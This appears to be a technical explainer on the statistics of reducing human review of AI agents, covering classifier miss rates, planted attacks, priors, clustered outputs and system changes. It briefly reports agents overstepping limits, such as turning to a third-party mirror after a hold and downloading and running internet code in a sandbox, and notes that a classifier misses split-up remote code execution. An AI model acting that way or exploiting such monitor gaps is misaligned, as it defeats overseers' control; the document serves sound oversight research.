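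Planted violations may not resemble real ones. Auto mode missed 17 percent of real overeager actions but only 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, though the type of violation may explain some of this difference. Mohl and colleagues found that their scanners almost always flagged an agent that announced it had seen the answers, but real agents rarely make it so obvious.

Planted violations can also be harder to catch than real ones. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved the classifier. To check that the improvement was general, Apollo included attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic warns against reading 7 percent as the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.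 The operator can get a more realistic figure by basing planted violations on past incidents in the same category and reporting the catch rate for each type of violation separately.

A small set of known acceptable outputs also leaves the false-block rate uncertain. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* measured false alarms on 35 correct program changes and describes the resulting intervals as wide. Even with no false alarms in 35, the upper bound on the false-block rate would be 8 percent, twenty times auto mode's reported rate. An AI reviewer can also reach a different verdict on the same output, so the study repeated some reviews, but 20 repeats could show only that the rate of such reversals was below about 16 percent.

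### Corrections for AI reviewers

If nobody has time to check each block, an operator can test the raw block rate against an adjusted threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets this threshold at the block rate expected for a category whose violation rate is exactly the tolerable rate. For a tolerable rate of 1 percent and auto mode's error rates, the threshold is 0.004 + (0.83 − 0.004) × 0.01, or 1.23 percent. The operator then has to show that the true block rate is below this threshold. One such test requires 1,175 reviews with no more than 8 blocks. A category with no violations passes it about 95 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the test that requires 299 reviews and no blocks.

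That calculation treats both error rates as exactly known. Feng and colleagues lower the limit to allow for uncertainty in each rate, based on how many human-labeled examples were used to measure it. With Anthropic's samples of 10,000 and 52, the limit in this example is still 8 blocks. If the same false-block rate had come from one false block in 250 acceptable outputs, the limit would fall to 4, and a category with no violations would pass only about half the time. When violations are rare, most outputs are acceptable, so a small error in *f* affects this test more than a larger error in *s*.

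*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval for the Rogan-Gladen estimate that accounts for both kinds of uncertainty. In simulations with a judge that wrongly accepted 30 percent of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected 10 percent of correct ones, the interval contained the true rate close to 95 percent of the time. The paper also shows that the estimate remains valid if violations are more common in the test of the reviewer than in normal use, as long as the reviewer treats each kind of output the same way in both. An operator can therefore measure *s* on a set made up entirely of planted violations.

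Having people label random outputs and ignoring the AI judge sometimes gives a more precise estimate of the violation rate than using the same number of human labels to correct the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when each method is more precise. With auto mode's error rates and unlimited judge verdicts, their condition favors correcting the judge only if the violation rate is above about 0.7 percent. Below that, false blocks make up such a large share of all blocks that subtracting them adds more uncertainty than the extra verdicts remove.

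The correction can also fail if an operator measures the reviewer's error rates on one model's outputs and reuses them for another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded two other models' answers to biology questions. Mistral Large's *J* was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, with an interval that included zero for the second. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse. An operator who replaces the model behind a category should therefore measure the reviewer's error rates again on the new model's outputs, even if the reviewer hasn't changed.

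## How do base rates across categories change the answer?

After 29 clean reviews, an operator can rule out a violation rate of 10 percent or more at 95 percent confidence. This means that at most about 5 percent of bad categories, those with rates that high, would pass the test. The share of passing categories that are bad also depends on how many were bad to begin with, so passing doesn't by itself mean that a category has a 95 percent chance of having a violation rate below 10 percent.

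The *base rate* here is the share of candidate categories that are unsafe to graduate. It differs from the violation rate, which is measured over the outputs within one category. The calculations below again assume that outputs are independent and the reviewer makes no mistakes.

### One hundred candidates

Suppose an operator has 100 candidate categories. Twenty have a violation rate of 10 percent, which the operator won't accept, and the other 80 have a rate of 0.1 percent. Nobody knows which are which.

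A bad category has a 34.9 percent chance of getting through ten reviews without a violation, so about 7 of the 20 bad categories pass. A good category has a 99 percent chance, so about 79 of the 80 good ones pass. Of the 86 categories that pass, 7 are bad, or 8.1 percent. If the operator requires 29 clean reviews instead, about one bad category and 78 good ones pass, and the bad share falls to 1.2 percent.

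The same test gives very different results with other base rates.

| Bad share of candidates | Bad share of graduates after 10 clean reviews | After 29 | After 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 20% | 8.1% | 1.2% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 26% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 58% | 16% | 0.8% |

An operator can estimate the base rate by thoroughly auditing some past candidate categories, but a small audit gives an imprecise estimate. If 4 of 20 audited categories are bad, the estimate is 20 percent, with a two-sided 95 percent interval of 6 to 44 percent. Across that interval, the share of bad categories among those that graduate after 29 clean reviews could range from 0.3 to 3.6 percent.

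Letting failed categories retry undoes much of the benefit. After the first round of ten reviews, about 14 categories have failed, and 13 of them are bad. If all 14 get a second round, about 85 percent of those that pass it will be bad. If failed categories can retry without limit, all 100 eventually graduate, and the bad share of graduates climbs back to 20 percent. Requiring 29 clean reviews only slows this down. After five rounds, the bad share is about 5 percent, compared with 18 percent when ten are required.

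### Why clean results carry less evidence when violations are rare

The calculation is shorter in odds. The odds that a candidate is bad start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. Ten clean reviews have a probability of 0.349 if the category is bad and 0.990 if it is good, which gives a *likelihood ratio* of 0.349/0.990, or 0.35. Multiplying 0.25 by this ratio gives odds of 0.088, which is a probability of 8.1 percent.

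Kaur uses the likelihood ratio to measure how much a clean safety test proves about an AI model. The *evidential ceiling* is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a given testing budget. For a test of *n* prompts with no harmful output, the ratio is

[(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*

where *p*ᵤ is a harm rate that would be too high and *p*ₛ is an acceptable one. The table applies this to 520 prompts and, as Kaur does, sets the acceptable rate at half the other. The last column assumes that the two rates were equally likely beforehand.

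| Rates compared | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Chance that the higher rate is the true one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% |

At the lowest harm rates, 520 clean reviews barely change the odds, because all 520 are likely to be clean either way. The chance of that is 59 percent at a harm rate of 0.1 percent and 77 percent at half that rate.

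If the harm rate is either 1 or 0.5 percent, you would expect about five or about three harmful outputs in 520, so seeing only one favors the lower rate. When both rates are very low, one harmful output instead roughly doubles the odds of the higher rate, however many prompts the test contains. Kaur calculates that for 520 prompts, one harmful output and a clean record are equally strong evidence at a harm rate of about 0.13 percent. Below that rate, one harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean record.

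The hundred candidates show the same effect. If the 20 bad categories had a violation rate of 1 percent instead of 10, ten clean reviews would lower the bad share only from 20 to 18.6 percent. Lowering it to 1.6 percent would take 299 clean reviews.

The base rate and the cost of a mistake determine how far the odds need to fall. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay. If the two rates in the first row of the table are equally likely at the start, the regulator needs 915 clean prompts. If the odds start at 1 to 4, as with the hundred candidates, 639 would be enough.

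For rare harms, Kaur recommends tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a red-team campaign, in which testers actively try to provoke harm, succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. One failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1 percent. These success rates are illustrative, and measuring real ones requires models already known to be safe or unsafe. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds provides no evidence when it fails.

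### Choosing a prior

Real categories don't fall into two neat groups. A Bayesian calculation therefore usually starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes how likely each violation rate is before the reviews begin. The convenient choice is a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), which works much like an earlier record with α violations and β acceptable outputs. After *k* violations in *n* reviews, the updated distribution is Beta(α + *k*, β + *n* − *k*). The chance that the next output is a violation is

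(α + *k*) / (α + β + *n*)

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. The formula then becomes (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), Laplace's *rule of succession*, which gives the estimate of 1 in 12 after ten clean reviews. Pierre-Simon Laplace used the rule to calculate the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow, and added that anyone who understood why it rises should be far more confident. An operator who knows how similar categories have performed also has information that the rule doesn't use.

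The table compares the uniform prior with the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), and with an informed prior, Beta(1, 99), which suits an operator whose past categories averaged a violation rate of 1 percent.

| Prior | Chance beforehand that the rate is below 1% | Chance of a violation on the next output after 10 clean reviews | Clean reviews for a 95% probability that the rate is below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
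| Uniform | 1% | 8.3% | 298 |
| Jeffreys | 6% | 4.5% | 191 |
| Informed | 63% | 0.9% | 200 |

The uniform prior requires 298 clean reviews, almost the same as the 299 required by the ordinary bound. This prior gives a category only a 1 percent chance of meeting the threshold before any reviews. An operator who starts with that belief can treat the ordinary bound's confidence level as the probability that the category meets the threshold after a clean record, but few operators would propose a category for graduation if they thought its chances were that low.

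*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different "noninformative" priors can also give conflicting advice when no events have occurred, and in the table their answers differ by more than 100 reviews. The statistician Kerman points out that the choice of prior matters most in this situation, and that some supposedly noninformative priors lead to absurd conclusions. With Beta(0.01, 0.01), for example, a single clean review gives a 95 percent probability that the violation rate is below 1 percent.

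This supports the common objection that priors are arbitrary. In *Letters to the Editor*, Browne responded to the paper on informative priors by writing that an investigator unwilling to state a prior will want a classical upper limit. The operator who chooses the prior may also want less review, which is a conflict of interest. Someone who starts from Beta(1, 299) already has a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 1 percent and needs no reviews.

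In response to a similar worry about rigged priors, the statistician Gelman (2017) argues that analysts should justify every part of a model and keep a "paper trail" of their decisions. He adds that conventional choices can mislead too. He blames a uniform prior for wrong claims in papers on beauty and sex ratios, because it did not reflect a large literature showing that sex ratios vary very little.

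Before the reviews for graduation start, the operator should write down a prior based on audited categories. The operator should then repeat the calculation with a more pessimistic prior. Disagreements about the prior matter less as the record grows longer. In the table of base rates, two people who put the share of bad candidates at 2 and 80 percent would disagree sharply after ten clean reviews, but after 59 both would expect fewer than 1 percent of graduates to be bad.

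### Conservative Bayesian inference

An operator may be able to defend only part of a prior. For example, audits might show that about 80 percent of similar categories have violation rates of 0.1 percent or less, but reveal little about the rest. *Conservative Bayesian inference* uses only the defensible part and assumes the worst about everything else. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) is an early statement of the approach.

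Suppose the operator has prior confidence θ that the violation rate is no higher than ε, and wants to show that it is below a tolerable rate *p*. After *n* clean reviews, the worst case puts the good possibilities at exactly ε and the bad ones just above *p*, where they are hardest to detect. The probability that the category is acceptable is then at least

θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

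This is the same calculation as for the hundred candidates, with θ at 80 percent, ε at 0.1 percent and *p* at 10 percent. The table lowers *p* to 1 percent and varies θ.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% | Clean reviews for a 95% probability that it is below 1% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

The ordinary bound needs 299 whatever the operator believes. The conservative method needs fewer only if prior confidence is above about 56 percent.

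*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to driverless cars. It calculates how many miles without a fatality would show, at 95 percent confidence, that a car is at least as safe as a human driver. The classical method, used in an earlier RAND Corporation study, requires 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90 percent confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human needs 69 million, while one who is 10 percent confident of this needs 476 million.

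Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence on the share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that later proved sound. For an operator, that is the share of past candidates for reduced oversight that deserved it. Clean tests can't support a stronger claim than the prior allows, so someone who can't justify any prior confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent can't use this method to show a rate of 0.05 percent.

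The method requires many more reviews after a violation. The worst case then assumes that a good category is as close to perfect as the prior allows, so a violation is strong evidence that the category isn't good. With 80 percent prior confidence, the operator in the table needs 173 reviews if all are clean. The total rises to 621 if one is a violation and the operator can defend the claim that no category has a violation rate below 0.01 percent. Without such a minimum, no number of clean reviews would be enough, because the worst case would include a perfect category, which could never have produced the violation.

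Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measure how much a conclusion can depend on parts of a prior that have not been justified. Their example is Littlewood and Wright's reactor software, which needed 4,602 successful demands under a uniform prior. They keep only the probability that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000. Assuming the worst case within each range raises the requirement to 46,861 demands. They also caution that no prior is conservative for every purpose. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that the worst-case prior for a bound on the failure rate was too optimistic when they used it to calculate the expected failure rate.

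The operator still has to justify θ. For a monitor that either allows or overrides a driverless car's planned actions, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) suggests using independent test results, experience with comparable systems and structured interviews with experts. If the evidence supports materially different values of θ, the paper recommends a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation for each value.

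### Pooling similar categories

Pooling means using reviews of one category as evidence about another. It is attractive for categories with few outputs, which might take years to build their own records, but it can hide a category with a high violation rate. Suppose an operator combines nine categories that have 100 clean reviews each with a tenth that has only five. The combined record of 905 clean reviews puts an upper bound of 0.33 percent on the violation rate. But if the tenth category's rate were 10 percent, its five reviews would still all be clean 59 percent of the time.

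A compromise is to derive a prior from the other categories and update it with each category's own record. Using the informed prior above, Beta(1, 99), is like starting every new category with 100 reviews and one violation. A good category then needs about 100 fewer reviews, but a bad category's estimated violation rate is too low. If a category has three violations in 30 reviews, its observed rate is 10 percent, but the estimate with this prior is only 3.1 percent. Beta(1, 99) gives almost no chance to rates above 10 percent, so it treats a bad category as a good one with bad luck. Under the prior for the hundred candidates, which includes a separate bad group, the same record makes it almost certain that the category is bad. If past audits found a few categories that were much worse than the rest, the prior should include such a group.

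Zhao and colleagues study the same problem for a car that is about to enter a second city after completing the 69 million fatality-free miles required in the first. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no more testing. If the assessor is 99 percent sure, the car needs about 19 million fatality-free miles there. At 80 percent, it needs about 170 million, more than twice the original requirement, because the assessor has replaced a strong belief about the car's safety with a weaker belief that the two cities are alike.

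Taneja and Weber acknowledge that pooling resources within a class of action would reduce the number of approvals an agent needs, but they prefer to keep each record separate. A reasonable compromise is to pool only categories that share a model, prompt and data source, and to require a minimum record from each. If one category has a violation, the operator should evaluate that category alone.

### Many categories at once

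Taneja and Weber's figure of about five wrong graduations per 100 counters, and the corresponding 99.4 percent chance of at least one, apply only if every category has exactly the tolerable violation rate. Real portfolios also contain good categories, which can't graduate wrongly, and very bad ones, which seldom pass. Among the hundred candidates, 20 are bad, with violation rates of 10 percent, and requiring 29 clean reviews lets through about one of them on average. If their violation rates were 20 percent, the average would be 0.03.

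Even if few bad categories graduate, they can be a large share of those that do. If 95 of the 100 candidates had a violation rate of 10 percent, about 4.5 of them would pass 29 reviews. Nearly all of the five good candidates would pass too, so almost half of the graduates would be bad.

One solution is to split the error allowance across categories. To keep the chance of any wrong graduation among 100 categories to 5 percent, the operator allows each a 0.05 percent chance. Ruling out a 10 percent violation rate then takes 73 clean reviews instead of 29, and ruling out 1 percent takes 757 instead of 299. The stricter test also holds back more good categories. A category with a 0.1 percent violation rate has a 47 percent chance of getting through 757 reviews without a violation, compared with 74 percent for 299.

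The alternative is to control the *false discovery rate*, which here is the expected share of graduates that are bad. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995. For 100 categories and a limit of 5 percent, it works like this:

1. For each category, calculate the chance that a category at the lowest unacceptable rate would have a record at least as good. For *n* clean reviews and a rate of 10 percent, this is 0.9^*n*.
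2. Rank the categories from the smallest chance to the largest.
3. Find the last category whose chance is no more than 0.05 percent times its rank.
4. Graduate that category and every one ranked before it.

Each category needs fewer clean reviews when more categories have clean records. If only one category has a clean record, it needs 73 clean reviews, but if at least 77 do, 31 each are enough. The table compares the methods for the original hundred candidates.

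| Method | Clean reviews per category | Good categories that graduate, of 80 | Bad categories that graduate, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test each at 95% confidence | 29 | 77.7 | 0.9 |
| Limit the bad share of graduates to 5% | 31, if at least 77 qualify | 77.6 | 0.8 |
| Limit the chance of any bad graduate to 5% | 73 | 74.4 | 0.01 |

Splitting the allowance makes sense for a few categories in which even one wrong graduation would be serious. For a large portfolio of categories whose mistakes are easy to reverse, limiting the bad share requires far fewer reviews. But the ranking procedure compares all the records together, so the operator has to decide in batches, perhaps once a quarter. Categories that fail shouldn't automatically join the next batch, because most of them will be bad.

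## When does a clean record fail to predict later outputs?

The bound of 1 percent after 299 clean reviews assumes that the outputs are independent, that the system runs later as it ran under review, and that its inputs stay the same. A clean record can't confirm these assumptions. If any of them is false, even an accurate record can predict the next thousand outputs poorly.

### Outputs that go wrong together

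Outputs from one session often share a cause, such as a misread instruction, so they tend to be all right or all wrong together. The *intraclass correlation*, *r*, measures this tendency. It is 0 if outputs in the same session are no more alike than outputs from different sessions, and 1 if every session is entirely good or entirely bad. For sessions of *m* outputs, the *design effect* is

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

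*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) takes this formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing the number of reviews by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent reviews that would be equally informative.

If 299 clean reviews come from sessions of about ten outputs and *r* is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, and the effective sample is about 81. The upper bound on the violation rate rises from 1 percent to about 3.6 percent, and lowering it to 1 percent again takes about 1,100 clean reviews in total.

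Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes the variance of an estimate, not the chance of a clean record. The better method is a beta-binomial model, which gives each session its own violation rate, drawn from a beta distribution. In this example, the model gives a bound of about 2.3 percent, which falls to 1 percent after about 700 clean reviews.

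An operator who can't estimate *r* can count sessions instead of outputs. Thirty clean sessions show that at most 9.5 percent of sessions contain a violation, and if sessions are the same size, the violation rate per output is no higher. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes 299 clean sessions, or about 2,990 outputs.

You can't estimate *r* from a clean record, because it contains no violations whose clustering you could measure. You have to estimate it from earlier records or similar categories, and published values vary a lot. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 when agents repeatedly attempted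 the same questions on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require reasoning and tools. The highest of these correlations, about 0.9, comes from *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice with about 45 questions per underlying rule. Its several thousand questions were therefore equivalent to only about 130 independent ones.

None of these studies measured violations, and the correlation depends on what you measure. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) reports that the same 1,000 rows of data were worth 217 independent rows for a question about the median and 621 for one about the 95th percentile. The correlation was weaker for rarer events. Violations might follow the same pattern, but a faulty template that is seldom used would make them both rare and tightly clustered.

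Uneven session lengths reduce the effective sample further. If half the sessions have 1 output and half have 19, the average is 10, but most outputs come from long sessions. Noonan shows that *m* should then be the size-weighted mean, which is 18.1 here. This lowers the effective sample from 81 to 49.

People who audit only a sample learn more from one output in each of 30 sessions than from ten in each of three. Mustahsan and colleagues similarly recommend spending a fixed benchmark budget on many tasks with a few runs each.

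### The record includes the reviewer

Dependence requires more reviews of the same kind, but more reviews don't solve a problem that Taneja and Weber raise. In OATS, a human approves every run that counts toward graduation, and graduation then removes the human. The record therefore measures the failure rate under review, while the operator needs to know the rate without it.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are violations, and the reviewer blocks 45 of them. The other 955 proposals take effect, including 5 violations, so the log of completed work has a violation rate of about 0.5 percent. If the operator stops reviewing the category on that evidence, the rate rises to 5 percent.

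Taneja and Weber know of no way to close this gap using only their approval record. An operator can close much of it by saving each proposal before anyone edits or blocks it, then judging every saved proposal against the policy. In the example, that log would contain all 50 violations, though the judge may miss some.

Even a complete log of proposals comes from an agent working under review, and review changes what the agent proposes next. Taneja and Weber saw this when they had an agent install published add-ons inside disposable containers. In one case, the agent tried an ordinary installation, which OATS held for routine approval. The agent then tried a third-party mirror, which OATS blocked as remote code execution. Without the first hold, the agent might never have made the more dangerous proposal.

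Restrictions can also hide violations. In an early run of the same experiment, commands didn't execute, and the agent attempted a forbidden action on 4 of 54 add-ons (7.4 percent). In a later run, permitted commands did execute, and the agent attempted a forbidden action on 23 of 53 (43.4 percent). When commands didn't execute, the agent spent its turns working out whether its tools worked and never reached the installation step. The experimenters also chose the add-ons differently in the two runs, so execution may not explain the whole increase.

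Review has the least effect on the first proposal in each task. If later proposals have a very different violation rate from first ones, the reviewer's responses are probably shaping the agent's behavior. Kaur notes that models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

The only way to measure directly how often violations occur without enforced review is to let some tasks run without it and check them afterwards. The operator should pick these tasks at random and either limit them to actions that are easy to reverse or run them in a sandbox. If 299 such outputs are independent and contain no violations, the ordinary 1 percent bound applies to unreviewed operation. A sandbox can also distort the result. In one container, a package manager failed and the agent downloaded and ran code from the internet, which it might not have done on a normal laptop.

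### Changes to the system or its inputs

A clean record describes the system that produced it, which for an agent includes more than the model. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark, treats safety as a property of a model combined with a particular *harness* (the software that gives it instructions, context and tools) and environment.

A model's failure rate can rise sharply when only its harness changes. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, both without a harness and inside five scientific harnesses. They counted a request as a failure if any of three attempts produced a harmful answer. GPT-5.2 failed on 2 percent of direct requests without a harness, but on 20, 24 and 72 percent inside three of the harnesses. The other two barely changed its rate, and none of the five raised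 the rate for GPT-6-Luna. Harmful requests are a severe test, so failure rates in ordinary categories may change less. But nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.2's record without a harness which harnesses would be safe, and the paper recommends testing again whenever the model, instructions, tools or control logic change.

A prompt change can matter as much as a new model. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied five parts of an agent's setup on four scientific tasks and found that the information in the prompt affected scores more than the size of the model or the time allowed. They measured task performance, not policy violations, but their result is a reason not to treat prompt edits as minor by default.

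Upgrading to a more capable model can also increase unsafe outputs if the old model's record was clean partly because it often failed to act. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, tested phone-operating agents at moments when the next tap could do harm. AutoGLM 9B took the unsafe action in 9.5 percent of cases, slightly less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.4 percent, but it did nothing useful in 71.5 percent of cases. When it did take a relevant action, it chose the unsafe one a third of the time, compared with a seventh for Gemini. If a successor took relevant actions as often as Gemini but still chose the unsafe one a third of the time, its unsafe rate would be about 24 percent.

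A clean record can fail to predict later outputs when conditions outside the system change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it still applies. For example, tests of a trading agent in calm markets remain accurate after a market crash, but they no longer justify letting it trade alone. Shajari proposes recording the conditions that each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change triggers new tests only for the evidence it affects.

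I would treat the common changes as follows.

| Change | What to do with the old record |
|---|---|
| New model, tool or source of information, or a substantial prompt change | Void it and start a new sample |
| Minor edit of a kind that has rarely mattered before | Discount it |
| Same kinds of input in different proportions | Keep it, but raise the bound |
| New kind of user or input | Keep it for the old kinds only |
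| New definition of a violation | Keep the outputs and judge them again |
| New reviewer | Keep it, with the old reviewer's catch rate |
| Outside conditions unlike those during the reviews | Void it |

To decide how much to discount a clean record after a change, the operator needs to know how often similar changes have affected the violation rate. Suppose nine in ten minor edits don't affect it, and one in ten makes the category as uncertain as a new candidate. If 20 percent of new candidates are bad, with violation rates of 10 percent, the chance that the edited category is bad is about 2 percent. Ten more clean reviews lower that chance to 0.7 percent. A new candidate would need about 34 clean reviews to reach the same level.

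When the shares of different kinds of input change, the operator can multiply the old bound on the violation rate by the largest factor by which any share grew. If refund requests go from 10 to 30 percent of a category and no other share more than triples, a bound of 1 percent becomes 3 percent. This covers the worst case, in which every violation involves a refund. It assumes that the requests within each kind haven't changed. For a kind of input that was absent before, the old record gives no bound. Kaur makes the same point about safety benchmarks, whose prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to real chatbot queries.

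An operator may hope to keep relying on a clean record after a model upgrade by showing that the new version behaves like the old one. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, suggests running both versions on a fixed set of requests and measuring *D*, the share on which they choose a different type of outcome, such as answering or escalating. It cautions that this measure misses changes in the content of an answer. For decisions about reducing oversight, *D* should instead be the share of requests on which one version commits a violation and the other doesn't. The new version's violation rate is then at most the old version's rate plus *D*.

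Comparing a new version's outputs with the old version's gives a weaker bound than reviewing the same number of new outputs directly. If the old version has 299 clean reviews and a comparison on another 299 random requests finds no differences, splitting the 5 percent allowance for error between the two gives a bound of 1.2 percent for each. The bound on the new version's failure rate is then about 2.5 percent, whereas 299 clean reviews of its own outputs would have given 1 percent. The comparison is worthwhile if software can do it with little effort, for example by checking whether the two versions issue identical commands. If outputs matched on 3,000 requests, the bound would be about 1.35 percent.

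### Rare dangerous outputs in a safe category

A record can also mislead when nothing changes, because a bound on a category's average doesn't apply to each kind of output within it. For example, suppose the tolerable violation rate for a category of shell commands is 1 percent. One command in 100 deletes files, a fifth of those deletions are violations, and all other commands are acceptable. The category's violation rate is then 0.2 percent, well below the limit, even though the rate for deletions is 20 percent.

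This category has a 55 percent chance of getting through 299 reviews without a violation, and a 98 percent chance of passing the longer test, which allows up to five violations in 1,049 reviews. Passing is statistically correct in both cases, because the true average violation rate is below 1 percent. But at 20 commands per working day, the agent will wrongly delete something about once every five weeks.

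The operator can avoid this by making deletions a separate category. The table shows how long each part takes to produce 299 outputs for review.

| Category | Share of commands | Commands needed for 299 reviews | Time at 20 per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All commands together | 100% | 299 | 3 weeks |
| Everything except deletions | 99% | 302 | 3 weeks |
| Deletions | 1% | 29,900 | 6 years |

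The split hardly delays reducing oversight of the routine commands. The operator can't realistically collect enough clean reviews to reduce oversight of deletions, but reviewing all of them takes only about one review a week, so the operator still saves 99 percent of the work. Splitting adds far more reviewing when the subcategories are equally common. Ten of them need about 2,990 clean reviews in total, instead of 299, to support the same claim about each.

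The operator has to define the split by something visible before the output takes effect, such as the type of command or the recipient of an email. The operator should also choose the split before looking at the violations, because moving each violation into a new category afterwards would make any record clean. If a violation does reveal a dangerous subtype, the operator should separate that subtype and start a new sample for the rest.

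Automatic sorting can miss dangerous outputs. In Taneja and Weber's installation experiment, 145 of 170 decisions fell into one class for generic shell commands. Their classifier assigns a command to the most severe class it matches, which keeps many dangerous commands out of that class. But it recognized none of three test cases that downloaded a script, made it executable and then ran it in separate steps, because no step counts as remote code execution by itself.

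### Tasks with many steps

A task with many steps is more likely to contain a violation than any single step is. An operator who cares about whole tasks should therefore review each task as a whole and count it as one unit.

A different problem arises when the harm requires several steps in order, such as finding a password, copying data and sending it out. Complete successes are rare, so evaluators often start an agent from a prepared state before each milestone and test whether the agent can get past it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, October 2026) shows that if the agent fails every time, what evaluators can conclude depends on what a failed attempt erases.

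Suppose an evaluator wants to keep the chance that an agent completes a sequence of four milestones below 1 percent. The agent has tried each milestone ten times and failed every time. If all four milestones have the same success rate, those 40 failures rule out a rate above about 8.8 percent with 97.5 percent confidence.

| Effect of a failed attempt | Attempts the record covers |
|---|---|
| The agent returns to the beginning | 169, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof |
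| The agent keeps all its progress | 10 |

If a failure erases all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row. At a success rate of 8.8 percent, that happens about once in 17,000 tries at the full sequence. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures between them. With *B* attempts and a small success rate *p* at each of *k* milestones, the chance of completion is roughly *Bp*^*k* if failure erases progress and (*Bp*)^*k*/*k*! if it doesn't.

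The same clean record is therefore much weaker evidence about an agent that keeps files or memory after a failure than about one whose workspace is wiped each time. Wiping the workspace helps only if no useful progress survives elsewhere, such as in an email the agent has already sent.

These figures also assume that, whatever has happened before, the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than it was from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the tests don't check this. Suppose a hidden condition, such as an unusually permissive server, holds in 1 percent of deployments and lets the agent succeed at every step. Tests from fresh starts would give each of two milestones a success rate of 1 percent. If successes were independent, the agent would pass both in two attempts once in 10,000 deployments. It actually does so once in 100, because the same condition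 lets it pass both.

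## How low must the violation rate be?

Somebody has to choose a tolerable violation rate before an operator can calculate how many clean reviews are enough to rule out a higher one. The formulas can't determine the tolerable rate, because it depends on how many outputs the category produces, how much harm a violation does and who bears that harm.

### From a yearly budget to a rate

A rate that sounds low can still mean regular violations. Taneja and Weber note that at a failure rate of 0.5 percent, 1,000 unattended actions will produce 5 failures on average, with a 99.3 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.995^1000). They advise operators with a quarterly failure budget to calculate the number of reviews from it.

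Suppose a category produces 20 outputs per working day, or 5,000 a year, and the operator can accept five violations a year. The tolerable rate is then 5 in 5,000, or 0.1 percent, which requires 2,995 clean reviews, or about seven months of output. If the operator can accept only one violation a year, the tolerable rate is 0.02 percent, which requires about 15,000 clean reviews, or three years of output.

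The time needed to justify reducing oversight doesn't depend on how many outputs a category produces. If it produces *V* outputs a year and the limit is *B* violations a year, the tolerable violation rate is *B*/*V*. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is this low takes 3*V*/*B* clean reviews, or 3/*B* years if every output is reviewed. A limit of one violation per decade would therefore require thirty years of full review without a violation.

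The budget is also only an average, so a category with a violation rate of exactly 0.1 percent will have more than five violations in 38 percent of years. To stay within five in 95 percent of years, its rate can be no higher than about 0.052 percent. Showing that takes about 5,700 clean reviews.

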